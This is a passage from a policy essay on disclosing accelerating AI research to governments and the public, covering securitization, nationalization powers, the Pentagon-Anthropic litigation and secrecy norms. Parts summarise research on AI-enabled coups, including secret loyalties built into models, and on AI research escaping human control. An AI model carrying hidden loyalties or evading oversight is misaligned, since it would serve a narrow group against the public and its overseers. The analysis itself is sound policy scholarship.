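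Appeals go to a panel of senior officials, and only the president can overturn its decisions. According to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. Deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg conceded in an October memo that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications". Nobody knows how common such errors are across the government. The last usable count of classification decisions, for 2017, recorded 58,501 original decisions and 49 million cases in which someone carried an existing classification into new material, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

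The ban may discourage a careful official from hiding a mistake, but it is unlikely to get a wrongly classified warning released in time to be useful. A company that has already published its own estimate does not need to wait for the panel. Even if officials keep their evaluation secret, outsiders can ask them about the company's figure.

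## Securitization and nationalization after governments learn first

Officials who believe an acceleration warning may want to control both the research and who can read about it. They could declare an emergency, make the company serve the military ahead of its other customers, or buy the company. The usual worry is that giving a government a head start, especially a secret one, makes these steps more likely. This worry covers both securitization and nationalization, which can happen separately.

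### What securitization means

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It has three conditions:

1. Someone with authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a state.
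2. An audience accepts the claim.
3. That acceptance makes exceptional measures legitimate, meaning measures that break the usual rules.

A claim that no audience accepts is only a "securitizing move". The threat does not have to be to human life, so a president could meet the first condition by claiming that losing an AI race would end American independence. A government also does not have to use exceptional measures immediately, as long as people would now accept them.

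Critics complain that securitization theory is vague about who the audience is. This matters for a private warning, because a president might need to persuade only a dozen officials and committee leaders, and the public would learn of the emergency after the measures had begun.

A government can take a danger seriously without securitizing it. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from AI, but legislators debated it in public, and courts can review how officials apply it. Securitizing a danger is also different from classifying information about it. Officials can classify a routine evaluation without claiming that the country's survival is at stake, and governments can securitize a danger openly, as many did in 2020 when they closed schools and restricted travel because of COVID-19.

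Buzan and his co-authors generally regard securitization as a failure of normal politics, though sometimes a necessary one. Securitization lets a government act within days, but people who question the measures can look disloyal, and the measures often outlast the danger. Treating an acceleration in AI research as an emergency would cut short debate over questions such as whether the estimate of the acceleration is right and whether AI is causing it.

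### A threat to humanity or to one country

Macrosecuritization applies the same process to a threat to all humanity. In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears examined why it so often fails. He argued that it needs agreement among the great powers, because no higher authority can impose exceptional measures on them. When they are rivals, their leaders tend to fear one another more than the shared danger. After 1945, for example, American and Soviet leaders knew how destructive atomic weapons were but could not agree on international control, and both countries built more of them.

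Acceleration could follow the same pattern. "AI research may escape human control" describes a threat to everyone and gives all developers a reason to slow down, whereas "China may automate AI research first" describes a threat to the United States and gives American developers a reason to speed up. Because the same benchmark scores can support either claim, much depends on whose interpretation spreads first.

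Rival governments sometimes cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers were developing substitutes, and neither country expected the chemicals to decide a war, whereas many officials believe AI could.

The September 2026 briefing of the UN Security Council was an attempt at macrosecuritization, because Yoshua Bengio and the company executives described dangers to everyone. Sears's account would predict the American refusal to accept a global regulator, but Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue that month, so rivalry has not ruled out all cooperation.

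### Has the United States securitized AI?

Several events in 2026 look like securitization, but none clearly meets all three conditions.

| Event | Claim of existential threat? | Did an audience accept it? | Exceptional measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump puts the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy | No | No such claim to accept | No |
| Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" | No | No such claim to accept | No |
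| Officials stress the danger of not being first | Partly | Partly, since many officials and executives want to protect a lead over China | Not on this basis alone |
| The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Partly, but about one supplier | One court did, and another rejected a parallel claim | An unusual use of an existing law |

Clayton's appointment gives AI policy a stronger security emphasis, but he has described AI in fairly ordinary terms. Eastern Eye quotes him calling it both an opportunity and a threat, and saying that in such cases "you better get your arms around it." The task force he leads has no independent enforcement power.

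On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in websites, reports and other documents where the law allows. STL.News (2026) points out that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and that the order creates no new agency or enforcement power. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an official who reads that a company has built "SI" may think it has built something much more powerful than a chatbot. Anyone warning a US agency should therefore describe what the system can do and not rely on either label.

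The administration comes closest to claiming that survival is at stake when it talks about being first. Financial Express reports that it considers heavy regulation a threat to American competitiveness against China. But while Clayton said the risk of not being first was high, he did not claim that the country's survival depended on winning, and Trump dismisses warnings about AI itself. In public, the administration therefore treats AI mainly as a prize that a rival might take.

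Scientists and executives have already claimed that AI poses an existential threat, but people with power have mostly not accepted that claim or taken the emergency measures it would justify. A convincing private warning could quickly lead them to accept it, and outsiders would have no way to see that this had happened.

### From contracts to ownership

Strictly, nationalization means state ownership of a company or project. People often use "soft nationalization" to mean extensive government control without ownership. The forms of control differ in how the government gets them and what limits them.

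| Form of control | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The Pentagon asks to use AI for any lawful purpose | The company can refuse the contract |
| Security rules | Export controls; access logs for unreleased models | Each rule covers only certain transfers or companies |
| Compulsory reporting | President Biden's 2023 order requiring reports on AI training | The government gets information, not control |
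| Priority orders | The government goes to the front of the queue for a product | The product normally has to be one the company already supplies |
| Compelled contracts and allocation | Rationing of aluminium and copper during the Korean War | Courts have rarely tested these powers |
| Part ownership | The US government's 10% stake in Intel | Influence depends on voting rights and the size of the stake |
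| Full ownership | Britain's takeover of the bank Northern Rock in 2008 | It normally needs a statute and compensation |

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) counts subsidies, government purchasing and national-security vetoes as early nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun. Kalash is right that control usually grows in small steps. But by his definition, governments have nationalized most of farming and aircraft manufacturing, so it is more useful to name the particular power a government has gained.

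Ownership and control also don't always increase together. Kalash mentions reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5% stake. If those shares carried no votes, they would give the government less power over OpenAI's research than a single order to hand over computing power would.

The 2026 plans for the government to own part of the AI companies were mostly about sharing profits. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take 50% of the big AI companies and hold the shares in a public fund, which would also give the public a say in the technology's future. Senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about voluntarily giving up shares, and Trump told reporters that the idea was like "a partnership with the American public". The government's $10 billion holding in Intel had grown to $50 billion in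 less than a year, which makes such investments attractive whether or not AI research is speeding up.

### What the president can order

The strongest existing tool for directing a company is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president power over private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in Title I. The first lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which agencies do regularly. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary. Administrations have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, except to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

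How far these powers reach after an acceleration warning could depend on whether the company already sells the model that speeds up research. If it does, the government can probably demand to be served first. If the company uses the model only internally, the government would be demanding something no customer can buy, and federal regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can compel companies to make new products, but James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, finds no clear basis for this in the text.

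Officials might instead demand the chips the company planned to use for its next training run. The word "facilities" could cover a data centre, so the text supports this demand better, but no court has ruled on anything similar. Making a company retrain its model to remove safeguards would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product and choosing how a model responds may count as protected speech. In each case the company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary order, since disobeying the act can be a crime.

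When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the act was due to expire that September, so any order today depends on whether Congress has renewed it.

Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to more than 100 powers in other statutes, but none of them is a general power to take over a company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for example, deals with foreign threats, so it could help the president block a Chinese investor or customer but would be a poor basis for seizing an American developer. The Supreme Court has struck down most of the tariffs that Trump imposed using emergency powers, and Rozenshtein expects judges to be similarly sceptical of other sweeping claims based on vague wording.

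The main precedent on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a strike. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him this power.

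Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard test of presidential power. That power is greatest when the president acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes. Congress has not addressed the seizure of an AI company, so a president who seized one might fall into the uncertain middle category. A court would then look closely at the emergency, and evidence that AI research was accelerating could become part of the government's case.

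A legislature can remove these limits quickly. On 12 April 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law in one day that gave ministers control of British Steel's operations, though the government did not buy the company. Its Chinese owner was considering closing its blast furnaces. Parliament could do the same to an AI developer in London, but it would have to debate the reason in public.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

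The best recent test of what the US government can do to an AI company began as a contract dispute unrelated to the speed of research. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer with models on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

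Anthropic refused to change its terms. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company gave in by that Friday. The next day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren as saying that Congress had not passed the act to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies".

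Instead of carrying out Hegseth's threat, the government stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to make others stop too. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) opens by listing the measures that Trump and Hegseth announced. They declared the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. Rozenshtein had already pointed out the contradiction in threatening to compel supplies from a company while calling it too risky to buy from.

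Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. The statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that she did not think it applied to a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

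On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic had done this, whatever its motive, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government might use this power against other American suppliers whose restrictions it dislikes. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could reach most of the industry.

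On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of wider importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

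The dispute showed that the government could punish Anthropic much more easily than direct it. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and later sold shares to the public. But it lost its Pentagon work and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Competitors could see the consequences of refusing. By late February, several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. A smaller company with fewer other customers might have given in.

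Whether the government behaved reasonably depends partly on who should set limits on military AI. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that the armed forces cannot rely on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a fair point, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Rozenshtein would prefer Congress to write the rules, so that neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive decides alone.

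### The case for a state-led project

The best-known argument for a state-led project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It has four main premises:

1. Once AI can automate AI research, progress could speed up so much that superintelligence follows within about a year.
2. The first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
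3. Start-ups cannot protect their models from Chinese spies or manage so dangerous a transition by themselves.
4. A democratic government, with its chain of command and its checks and balances, is a better place for that power than a private company.

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028. He thought it would probably work with AI companies through defence contracts or a joint venture, much as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin, and would not have to own them. He also thought this was the least bad option.

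An acceleration warning directly supports only the first premise. A president who already believed the other premises could still read METR's estimate as a reason to start a project immediately.

The second premise is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear power. The attacker could not fully rehearse destroying every weapon, and the defender could hide weapons, use decoys or keep systems off networks. If Fearon is right, coming second would be less disastrous than Aschenbrenner assumes, and the government could be more cautious. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A president or rival who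 wrongly expected AI to be decisive might still race, or attack the other side's data centres.

### The case against a single project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asked in 2024 whether the West should have only one project to build AGI. Merging the companies would end the race between them, but it could also alarm China and intensify the race between countries. A single project would give spies fewer places to attack, though each successful theft would be worth more. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether centralising would reduce racing or improve security overall. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, because customers, governments and researchers would have no alternative to the single project. They leaned against centralising.

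*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's second premise but draws the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project by force before it succeeds. Racing also leaves less time to make the system controllable, and a government that won would hold enough power to threaten its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but each fears the other will cheat. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner depends on whether the two states could verify a deal. If they could not, restraint might only let the less careful state win.

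*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could threaten democracy. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and replacing these people with AI systems could remove that protection. The three main dangers the paper describes are AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into a model, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems by a small group. A secret state project would make exclusive access more likely and leave fewer outsiders able to look for hidden loyalties.

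The same dangers exist inside a company, so *AI-Enabled Coups* does not justify leaving executives unsupervised. The Washington court's reasoning reflects a version of this worry, since a company that trains a model can influence how it behaves when the government uses it. But the restrictions Hegseth wanted to remove covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are among the tools a coup would need. If the government had trained its own model, no outside supplier could have objected.

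### Whether private control is worse

Supporters of public ownership reply that the power is already concentrated in the hands of people nobody elected. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. The argument depends on three premises: voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, competition pushes companies to take risks with other people's safety, and regulation is too weak to correct this.

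The second premise has some support. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even Sam Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he added that this did not seem very likely at present. But national ownership would not end competition with China, which might push a state project to take similar risks.

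The first premise depends on voters knowing what the project is doing. Ownership by a public fund with published accounts could make AI more democratic, but voters would find a classified project harder to judge than a company that publishes risk reports. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) takes the opposite side from Ackerman. Thierer observes that people have called for political control during every major technological revolution. This is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they were all mistaken, since few people would want a free market in nuclear weapons.

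The arguments for government help with security and for compulsory reporting are considerably stronger than the argument for a single state-run project. Both measures would address Aschenbrenner's worry about spies without requiring one body to hold all the most capable models.

### Does telling the government first make state control likelier?

Telling the government first should be compared with telling it at the same time as everyone else. Suppose that a government has a 5% chance of taking control of a company within a year if nobody gives a warning, a 20% chance if everyone hears together, and a 25% chance if the government hears first. With these invented numbers, the warning adds 15 percentage points and the order adds 5. Someone who compared 25% with 5% would wrongly attribute all 20 points to the order.

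The effect of warning governments first can't be measured cleanly from history, but two cases suggest it isn't large. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a private letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium research could lead to extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt responded in October by creating a small committee, which initially received $6,000. The army took over large-scale work only in 1942, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was practical and the United States had entered the war. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public from the start, and Congress passed the law creating NASA within ten months. Both cases have other explanations, especially war and Cold War rivalry, but they suggest that whether a government believes it is in an urgent contest with a rival matters more than whether it heard first.

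The events of 2026 are consistent with this. Hegseth moved against Anthropic eight months before METR published its estimate, and no secret warning about acceleration is known to have prompted him. Public warnings can also strengthen the case for state power. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats posed by frontier models in a brief supporting the Pentagon. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation also suggests that speaking publicly does not protect a company from pressure.

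The order of warnings probably has a larger effect on what kind of control a government gets and whether anyone can resist it. Baker observes that a legal power can make a company cooperate merely by being available. Hegseth's threat became public within a day, which gave senators and lawyers a chance to respond. Within about ten days of Anthropic's lawsuit, the Washington court received briefs supporting the company from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The briefs didn't win the case there, but they helped make the dispute more difficult for the government. A company negotiating over a classified warning would have few such allies, and it might accept terms that officials could not have obtained in public.

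The first private meeting can also determine the purpose of any state involvement. If a company tells a president that its model puts America a year ahead of China and then asks for electricity and chips, it invites something close to a national project. It would be safer to keep the request narrow and leave out comparisons with China unless officials need them to judge a specific threat. The company should decide in advance how it will respond to a demand for control. It can tell officials at the start that any such demand will go to its board and lawyers and, where the law allows, to the relevant congressional committees.

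## The public's claim to be told and the limits on delay

Most of the people who will live with the results of faster AI research are not officials, legislators or developers. There are three reasons to tell them about it: they bear the risk, some of them can find errors in the evidence, and voters have to be able to judge the people in power. Each reason requires a different amount of detail, so someone can accept all three and still keep a good deal private.

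### What each reason requires

The argument from risk is about consent. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) describes the common democratic idea that collective decisions bind people only if they have in some way agreed to them, and that nobody really agrees when others have held back relevant information. Philosophers usually apply this idea to governments. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) examines the claim that people have a human right to the information they need to act autonomously, some of which is in government files. It points out that people disagree about what they need, so a law has to decide what they may know, and in doing so it also sets what the government may withhold.

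Most evidence of acceleration is in company files, but there is a precedent for making companies disclose the risks they impose on others. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required companies to report the dangerous chemicals they store. A company can keep a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but it must disclose the general type and justify the claim to the Environmental Protection Agency. An acceleration warning could work the same way. People at risk need to know the conclusion, the possible harm and the company's response, but not the training technique.

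Finding errors takes much more detail. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that average growth was slightly negative in countries with public debt above 90% of national income. Politicians cited the result for three years. Then a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained the economists' working spreadsheet and found several problems, including a formula that left out five countries. The corrected average was 2.2%. Herndon could not have found the formula error from the published conclusion, and nobody choosing trusted experts in advance would have thought of him. Someone checking a claimed speed-up would also need the underlying details, including the benchmark scores, the dates of the models and the method of analysis.

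Voters need a record of what officials knew and did. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, argues that elections cannot work as oversight if voters and rival candidates lack the information to judge an incumbent's performance. When voters get this information matters as much as how detailed it is. Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, two days before METR published its estimate for Anthropic. Voters therefore could not take the estimate into account, though there is no evidence that anyone chose the date for that reason.

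| Reason to tell the public | Minimum detail | Latest useful time | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| They bear the risk | The conclusion, the possible harm and the company's response | While people can still protect themselves or object | Techniques, raw data |
| Outsiders can find errors | Method, scores and uncertainty; ideally access to the models | Before anyone takes a decision that is hard to reverse | Techniques, model weights |
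| Voters must judge those in power | Who knew what, when, and what they did | Before the next election | Most technical detail |

A two-page public summary could satisfy the first and third rows but would do little for the second. A holder who publishes only a conclusion should therefore also give the evidence to several outside researchers who are free to disagree in public.

### Deep and shallow secrets

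In a 1999 essay, *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem that citizens cannot evaluate some policies because evaluating them in public would defeat them. As Mokrosinska reads him, he allows secrecy that is necessary and secrecy that meets a test he calls "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Under this test, the public can debate the rule for keeping secrets without seeing the secrets. A town can vote on whether its police may use unmarked cars, for example, without publishing where the cars will be.

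Necessity alone is a weak test for secrecy, because the people keeping the secret usually decide what is necessary. Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity cannot make executive secrecy legitimate. An essay on the Blog of the APA (2026) adds that a government claiming emergency secrecy needs some principle that permits it to exceed its normal limits.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) develops the distinction between deep secrets, which outsiders do not suspect, and shallow ones, which outsiders know someone is keeping. The distinction comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied it to private disputes such as those over contracts. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways. The examples below apply his measures to a developer that finds its research is going four times as fast as before.

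- **How many people know.** A secret among 12 executives is deeper than one among 400 employees.
- **What sorts of people know.** The secret is shallower if an outside evaluator and a congressional committee know too, because they have different duties and may object.
- **How much they know.** Outsiders may know nothing, or they may know that the developer measures its speed every quarter and does not publish the result.
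- **When they know.** A secret that lasts a week is shallower than one that lasts two years.

Pozen uses a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader to show why it matters what sorts of people know a secret. If a few Justice Department lawyers learn of the plot, they may try to stop it because their main job is to enforce the law. A larger group of intelligence officers might not. A company could apply this by telling one outside evaluator before it tells another 50 of its own engineers.

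People can respond to a shallow secret by demanding the missing information, suing for it or voting against whoever is withholding it. They cannot do any of this with a deep secret, and freedom-of-information laws do not help, because requesters have to describe the records they want. Pozen also argues that officials who keep a deep secret have little basis for believing the public would approve. To test that belief, they would have to tell more people, which would make the secret shallower.

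Whether a secret is deep also depends on how broadly one describes it. The general fact that AI research is speeding up is not secret, but a jump from twice to ten times the old pace could still be a deep secret.

### Four conditions for a legitimate delay

These arguments allow some delay, on four conditions:

1. **The public knows that something is missing.** Otherwise nobody can object.
2. **The rule for withholding it is public.** People can then debate the rule even though they cannot see what it covers.
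3. **The delay has an end date.** Agreeing in advance to secrecy is reasonable only if people can later judge how others used it.
4. **Someone independent can end it early.** Whoever benefits from the secret will tend to find reasons to extend it.

To be independent, this person must not answer to the company or to the officials who have already been warned. They also need access to the evidence and a legal right to publish their conclusion.

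US rules on disclosing cyberattacks are a fairly close precedent. Since December 2023, a company listed on a US stock exchange has had to disclose an attack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. If the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety, the company can wait 30 days. The attorney general can extend this to 60 days and, in extraordinary national security cases, to 120. Any longer delay needs an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

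| Arrangement | Does the public know something is missing? | Is the rule public? | Is there an end date? | Can anyone independent end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment | Yes, because METR kept the right to disclose them | Yes, but it covers anything non-public | No | No |
| Risk summaries sent to California under SB 53 | Yes, in general | Yes | No | No, though the company can publish its own copy |
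| Delayed notice of a cyberattack | Only that such delays are possible | Yes | Yes, normally within 120 days | Partly: the attorney general can refuse an extension but belongs to the government |
| The classified threshold for cyber-capable models | Yes | Partly | Usually after 10 to 25 years | No, because the president can overrule the appeals panel |

None of these meets all four conditions. METR's agreement with Anthropic is probably the easiest to improve. The two could agree that each redaction lapses after six months unless a third party, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, accepts a written reason for keeping it.

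### When the existence of a warning is itself the news

The requirement that developers tell the public when they are withholding information seems to fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose a developer finds that a new model can do all of the company's research unaided. If the developer announced that it was withholding an important finding about acceleration until 14 January, share prices would move within minutes and rivals would guess most of what it had found.

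A routine notice would solve much of this problem. On the first day of every month, each frontier developer could give a sealed measurement of its research speed to an outside evaluator and announce that it had done so. The evaluator would publish the result 30 days later. Since the notice would appear whatever the measurement was, it would reveal nothing about the result. The US Federal Reserve similarly waits three weeks to publish the minutes of each interest-rate meeting, without causing alarm.

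A finding made on the second of the month would wait about 60 days under this schedule, which is too long for a major breakthrough. The rules would therefore need an exception that requires the developer to tell the evaluator within 24 hours and allows perhaps 14 days before publication. The public would know that this exception existed, but for up to two weeks they would not know that a company was using it. The evaluator should publish the dates afterwards so that people can judge whether the company needed the time.

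Pozen suggests that hiding a policy completely is less objectionable in a crisis if the officials have clear legal authority, their aims are narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would be very harmful, and they acknowledge what they did as soon as possible. Two weeks of secrecy to protect a model from theft would meet these conditions reasonably well, but a secret national project to exploit the model would not.

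The possible effect on markets is a reason to tell all investors at once, preferably outside trading hours. It does not justify much delay, because waiting longer gives more insiders a chance to trade on the secret or leak it.

The fear of starting a race is a more serious reason for delay, but it has no natural end date, because rivals who would race on hearing the news today would probably also race in two months. A delay helps only if someone uses it for a task that will finish, such as securing the model or agreeing on limits with other governments. Once that task is done, the developer should publish the conclusion without revealing how far ahead it is or what techniques it used. Some risk of a race would remain, but a developer that stayed silent for that reason could do so until a rival caught up.

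### What securities rules require

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it must follow the SEC's Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), adopted in 2000. If a listed company's senior officials give important non-public information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also make that information public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and usually within 24 hours if it was accidental. Information is important if a reasonable investor would probably care about it when deciding whether to buy or sell. News that research had doubled in speed would very likely qualify.

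Regulation FD does not generally cover conversations with governments, journalists or independent evaluators. Anthropic could therefore warn the White House, CAISI or METR without publishing anything that day, though officials who traded on the warning could break insider-trading law. It could not normally warn a group of fund managers privately. It could tell a large shareholder such as Amazon if Amazon first agreed to keep the information confidential.

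These rules govern who must be told at the same time, and they do not require a company to publish everything important immediately. US companies must report every quarter and announce certain events within four business days, but faster AI research is not one of those events. Stock exchanges expect listed companies to promptly publish news likely to move their share price, with exceptions for legitimate business reasons. A company can therefore often stay silent for a while, as long as its earlier statements do not become misleading. If Anthropic had told investors that its research was not speeding up, it would have much less freedom to withhold a new measurement showing otherwise.

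OpenAI appears not to have listed its shares yet, in which case Regulation FD does not apply to it. The law against fraud still does, because it also covers sales of private shares. OpenAI can therefore give a private investor figures that it withholds from the public, but it cannot lie to that investor about them. As a result, the people financing the research may learn how fast it is going long before those who bear the risk.

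### Whether the public would panic

Officials often cite fear of panic as a reason for silence, and players in RAND's exercises worried about it early on. Decades of disaster research suggest that officials overestimate this danger. On 28 May 1977, a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements and found that most people had behaved considerately, often helping relatives, friends and strangers. Late warning did much more harm. Staff had tried to fight the fire before anyone told the guests in the crowded main showroom, where most of the victims died.

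In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess of Rutgers University distinguished three ways leaders can be involved in panic: they may fear that the public will panic, they may cause panic, or they may panic themselves. Researchers often call the last of these "elite panic". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for example, exaggerated reports of violence spread quickly, and the mayor moved about 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to stopping looters. Clarke and Chess presented their argument as suggestive, not as proof that leaders panic more often than other people.

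Elite panic is a reason to be careful about warning only a head of government. A small group that hears alarming news in secret and expects everyone else to react badly may invoke emergency powers when more advisers would have calmed it down.

The research on public panic applies less well to financial markets. People in a burning building usually gain little by trampling others, but a depositor who expects a bank to fail gains by withdrawing money before others do. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. A race between developers resembles a bank run more than a fire, since each may speed up because it expects the others to. The evidence against public panic is therefore a good reply to officials who fear crowds and hoarding, but it is little help in predicting how investors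 or rival companies would respond.

### The argument against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who warned the Senate about automated AI research in September 2026, had made the case against secrecy the year before. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The leaders of an AGI project will want to keep it secret for months, because they fear public backlash, faster rivals and a shutdown. Automated research makes this easier, since fewer people need to know.
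2. Only a few dozen people will then check whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
3. A group this small will probably miss something. The most likely result is a very powerful AI system that its makers wrongly believe they can trust.
4. Even if the system is trustworthy, it will give the group that controls it unprecedented power over everyone else.

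He expects companies to tell the president about the project partly to protect themselves. A president who hears about it only from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supports it would probably treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would start a race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out whatever the American public knew. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

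The claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can looks doubtful, because in 2026 OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic announced a six-week delay. Companies that have slowed can speed up again if a competitor's announcement frightens them. But both companies slowed during a year of very public incidents and warnings, so publicity may also have encouraged restraint.

Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that publicity would not spread power. The commenter argues that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI system would hold the power, and that if developers tried to let the public choose, the government would take over or a flawed vote would produce a nearly random result. This is a good argument against expecting publicity to make AGI democratic, but it does not affect the argument about safety, because outside researchers can find a dangerous fault without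 a public vote. Early publicity also gives courts and legislators a chance to act before a small group becomes too powerful to stop.

Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, though he thinks project leaders and officials exaggerate this cost. He wants companies to keep model weights private, as these files would let anyone run a model. Under his proposal, chief executives would promise publicly not to build AGI in secret. Once models reach an agreed score, companies would publish their best internal results and let at least 10,000 outside researchers test their internal models under close monitoring. They would also publish their argument that the models are safe and let employees criticise it without permission. He estimates this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger. The upper figure is optimistic, as most outside researchers would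 have less time and experience than the company's own staff.

### How much research to publish

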